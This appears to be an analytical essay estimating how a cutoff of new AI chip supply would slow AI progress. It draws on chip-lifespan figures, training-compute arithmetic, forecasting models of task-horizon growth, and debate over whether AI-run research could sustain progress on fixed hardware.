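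A leading company could outbid these users. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Starting with 10% to 15% of the world's AI chips, it could keep up that pace for 16 to 20 months before it had all of them. If several companies were bidding, each would have to slow down much sooner.

Some of this bidding has already begun. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. By May the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. After a cutoff, prices would probably rise much further, and developers would have to choose between selling computing time to customers and using it for research.

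### How long the chips would last

Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years, though the exact figure is disputed. Many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

The stock of chips has grown so fast that most of it is new, and it would shrink slowly at first as chips wore out. Of the 52 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, companies would have bought about 32 million in 2026, 13 million in 2025 and 7 million before that. The table shows how much would be left if every chip stopped working at the same age.

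| Years after the cutoff | Left if chips last 3 years | Left if chips last 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | Nearly all |
| 2 | 62% | 99% |
| 3 | None | 97% |
| 4 | None | 87% |
| 5 | None | 62% |
| 6 | None | None |

Real chips would fail more gradually. If a tenth of those remaining failed each year, 73% would be left after three years and 53% after six. Owners could also use broken machines for spare parts.

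Owners often stop using a chip while it still works, because a newer one does the same job more cheaply. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* finds that, for leading designs from the V100 onward, the last frontier model trained on a chip typically came out 3.9 years after the chip did, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. By that measure, the H100 should be dropping out of frontier training about now.

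A cutoff on new chips would remove the main reason to replace old ones early. An H100 draws about 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment roughly double that. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about 11 cents an hour, so an owner who could rent the chip out for even a dollar an hour would have good reason to keep it running.

### A large run on old chips

Older chips can still train large models. Suppose a developer has 10,000 H100s and uses them at 40% of their rated speed with 16-bit numbers. A run of 10^25 operations, the European threshold, would take

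10^25 / (10,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 86,400) ≈ 29 days

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The table gives the same calculation for other Nvidia chips, assuming a lower share of rated speed for the V100. The last column counts only the electricity that the chips themselves use.

| 10,000 chips | Share of rated speed | Time for 10^25 operations | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 (2024) | 40% | 12 days | 3 GWh |
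| H100 (2022) | 40% | 29 days | 5 GWh |
| A100 (2020) | 40% | 93 days | 9 GWh |
| V100 (2017) | 30% | 310 days | 22 GWh |

A tenth of the A100s and A800s sold since 2022 could perform 10^26 operations, the American threshold, in three months. Newer sites could do far more. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic–Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40% of its rated speed, it could match Grok 4's training run, the largest with a public estimate (5 × 10^26 operations), in three weeks. In a year it could complete a run about 17 times as large.

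These calculations leave out several things that make old chips less useful than their speed suggests, the first of which is memory. With common training methods, a model takes up about 16 bytes per parameter during training, for the parameter itself and the numbers used to adjust it. Llama 3.1 405B would need about 6.5 terabytes, the combined memory of 81 H100s with 80 gigabytes each or about 200 V100s with 32 gigabytes each. The data passing through the model needs additional memory.

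Older chips also put more load on the links between them, because matching the 10,000 H100s would take about 32,000 A100s or 105,000 V100s. Chips working on the same model constantly exchange results, and as their number grows, they tend to spend more time waiting for one another. Good engineering can reduce this delay, as DeepSeek showed with its H800s, which have slow links. But a run on 100,000 V100s would probably still fall well short of the 30% in the table.

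Newer chips also widen the gap by supporting number formats that older ones don't. The H100 can train twice as fast with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the A100 and V100 don't support. That makes it about six times as fast as an A100, instead of three. The V100 also lacks bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many developers prefer because it handles very large and very small numbers better.

Electricity would probably be a smaller obstacle after a cutoff than it is now, even though the V100 run uses more than four times as much as the H100 run. Power companies and builders would already have been preparing sites for new chips that were not delivered.

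Counting operations also understates what developers would lose if newer chips stopped arriving. Total arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold over the year, but Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold. Without new hardware, developers would have to get such gains from software.

### Why slower compute growth might slow everything else

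A developer with a fixed stock of chips can still improve its training methods, so the effect of cutting off new chips depends on how much those improvements rely on growing compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker model this with two equations, measuring capability by the length of tasks an AI can complete with a 50% success rate.

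The first equation makes task length depend on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is task length, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the methods. The second equation gives the speed at which methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute, and λ measures how much it helps. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ / A^β, so growth speeds up with more experimental compute and slows down as efficiency improves.

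If experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. When methods improve faster than that, A^β outgrows E^λ and progress slows, and when they improve more slowly, progress speeds up. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that at recent growth rates, settling takes only months.

The last step combines the equations. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then

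growth of task length = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage increase in task length from 1% more effective compute. All the terms in front of the growth of compute are constants, so halving that growth halves the growth of task length.

With the paper's estimates of 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, ten times the training compute multiplies task length by 2.8 if methods stay the same. Ten times the compute for both training and experiments multiplies it by 7.7, once better methods have had time to follow. Measured in doublings of task length, slightly more than half of that gain comes directly from training compute, and the rest comes from experiments.

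Two trends support the model. The task length METR measures doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's research compute also grew at a steady rate from 2018 to 2025. This is weak evidence that compute caused the growth in task length, because staff numbers and spending grew over the same years. Whitfill and colleagues also test a version of the model that includes researchers' labour. In that version, if OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute would reduce the growth of task length by about 45% instead of 50%.

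### The test on Llama and Qwen

If the model is right, each tenfold increase in training compute should multiply task length by the same factor at any scale, provided the methods stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families of different-sized models built with nearly the same methods. They estimated most task lengths from benchmark scores. For Llama they also used METR's own tasks, though they measured the results less carefully than METR usually does.

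A single slope explained 91% of the variation in task length across 30 data points, after allowing for differences in level between models and benchmarks. The largest models did somewhat worse than the line predicted. One reason may be that Meta trained all its Llama models on the same amount of data, so the largest had much less data per parameter than the smallest. Adjusting for this raised the share explained to 95%.

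This supports the first equation over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The test holds methods constant, so it provides no evidence about the second equation, which matters most after a cutoff. Whitfill and colleagues also acknowledge that two families are too few to be decisive. Their estimate of recent algorithmic progress, 3.5 times a year, has a 95% interval from about 2 to 37.

### Delays from a slowdown

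The paper then applies the model to OpenAI's spending plans, which imply that its compute will keep growing at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows.

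The delays would be longer if extra compute helped less as models grew, which the Llama and Qwen results weakly suggest. When Whitfill and colleagues included this effect, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

Results from 2026 suggest that these forecasts start too low. Anthropic reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at a time horizon of 40 hours, as Tom Cunningham and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. A working month is about four times as long, or two doublings, so the old trend would reach 40 hours in 2027 or 2028, about 14 months before it reached a month. The comparison is rough because models do best on research problems with a clear score to improve and still fail most complex debugging tasks.

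If progress is ahead of the trend, every date would come earlier, but a slowdown would matter just as much. A change in the speed of progress would be harder to reconcile with the model. Progress on Epoch AI's capability index sped up in April 2024, while OpenAI's compute grew at about the same rate in 2024 and 2025. If growth in task length also sped up, something besides the growth of compute must have contributed, and reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate.

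### If compute stopped growing altogether

The paper's forecasts are for slower growth. Its second equation can also describe a cutoff, although the calculation that follows is an extension and not one of the paper's results. If experimental compute is constant, E^λ is constant too, and the growth rate of efficiency falls only because improvements get harder to find. Starting from a rate g, after t years it is

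g / (1 + βgt)

and the total gain in efficiency is (1 + βgt)^(1/β). If methods improve threefold a year before the cutoff, g is ln 3, or about 1.1. With an illustrative β of 1, the gain after three years is 1 + 3 × 1.1, or about 4.3 times. At the old rate it would have been 27 times.

| Years after the cutoff | Gain at the old rate | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
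| 3 | 27 | 7.0 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 243 | 14 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 59,000 | 42 | 12 | 4.8 |

Nobody has measured β separately, but the estimate of 0.95 for λ/β gives a value of β for any assumed λ. If doubling experimental compute doubles the speed of discovery, λ is 1 and β is about 1.05. If progress follows the square-root rule in Gan's study of pauses, λ is 0.5 and β is about 0.53. The two middle columns are therefore the most relevant.

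The effect on task length is even larger, because training compute would stop growing too. With β at 1, task length would nearly double in three years, while the old trend would have multiplied it by 35. An advance that used to take one year would take more than 11 years, or about five years with β at 0.5. If methods were improving tenfold a year before the cutoff, as Ho guesses, the same advance would take five and a half years with β at 1.

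A real cutoff would slow progress less at first, because a leading company could make one-time gains by renting chips from other users for a year or more and by putting more of its compute into a single training run. Training a model with 17 times the compute used for Grok 4, which the New Carlisle site could do in a year, would by itself multiply task length by 3.6, a little more than a year's progress on the old trend.

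The long-term outlook is less certain because some methods work best in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better methods help only while there is enough training compute to use them. Capability would then stop rising some time after compute did, however clever the researchers were. But they point out that researchers may have favoured such methods because they expected compute to keep growing. If researchers knew it wouldn't, they would look for methods suited to the chips they had.

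### AI researchers on fixed hardware

The main objection to these estimates of long delays is that AI systems could do the research. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this by assumption. Their second equation includes experimental compute but not labour, so adding AI researchers would not change its result. They say the model applies only until AI can speed up its own development without more hardware, if that ever happens.

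Cunningham and colleagues work out when it would. Better methods produce a more capable AI, which adds to research effort, which produces better methods. Progress keeps accelerating without more compute or more people if

return to research × extra effort per point × points per efficiency gain > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It is set at 1 here because both have been growing about threefold a year. Capability is measured on Epoch AI's capability index, which rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency grows 2.7-fold. Each extra point must therefore add at least 1/6.5, or 15%, to research effort.

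They estimate the actual figure at 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. The true figure is probably lower, since people tend to overestimate such gains. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% a point.

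The margin is less secure than it looks. If methods are improving tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, while research effort grows threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the required figure falls to 7%. The figure from Anthropic's survey would then be high enough for acceleration, though METR's wouldn't. The effect per point also seems to be growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of Claude's decisions about AI research with people's. Mythos Preview did better than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

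Those who expect compute to remain a bottleneck reply that the effect per point would shrink if the hardware were fixed. AI systems doing research would still have to test their ideas, and if the number of researchers doubled while the number of chips stayed the same, each would have half as many chips for experiments. These systems also need chips to run on. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. After a cutoff, compute for such agents would have to come from experiments, training or customers.

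In the version of Whitfill's model that includes labour, labour accounts for about two thirds of research effort and experimental compute for one third. If compute stayed constant, effective research labour in this model would have to grow 5.6-fold every year to keep methods improving threefold. If labour grew threefold, methods would improve about twofold.

More efficient AI could supply some of that labour, because the same chips could run more and better agents. If nothing else helped, each doubling of efficiency would have to almost triple effective research labour to keep progress steady. This is conceivable, since better methods make agents more skilled as well as cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that small, cheap models will quickly match today's frontier models as training and use become more efficient.

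But that version of the model assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for missing experiments. If each discovery needs a fixed amount of testing, extra researchers soon add nothing. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier attempt by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu to measure how far labour can replace experiments was inconclusive. Barnett's catalogue supports the view that AI can keep advancing on fixed hardware, since half of the methods in it took no more compute than GPT-2, but the newer ones took far more.

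AIs that do research may also use up the easiest improvements quickly. A developer that runs its chips at 40% of their rated speed can get at most 2.5 times as much computing from them by using them better, whether people or AIs write the code. An AI that is good at this work could produce a burst of progress that ends when it reaches that limit. Progress would stay fast only if the AI could also improve the parts of training that are harder to test, such as the model's basic design.

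A cutoff would certainly break another feedback loop. Companies earn more money from more capable models and spend it on chips to build still better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a fuller version of their model, where it can sustain acceleration even if AI-run research alone can't. With no new chips to buy, companies could spend the extra revenue only on older chips, which would raise their price, or on people and data.

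The AI Futures Project expects a system better than the best human AI researchers in 2027, so a cutoff that January might come just before the dispute mattered most. AI companies could settle much of the dispute before then. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, and comparing how much progress they make. Using AI agents for the extra labour would make the trial cheaper. It would cost even less for a company to ask its research managers how much faster they would work with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
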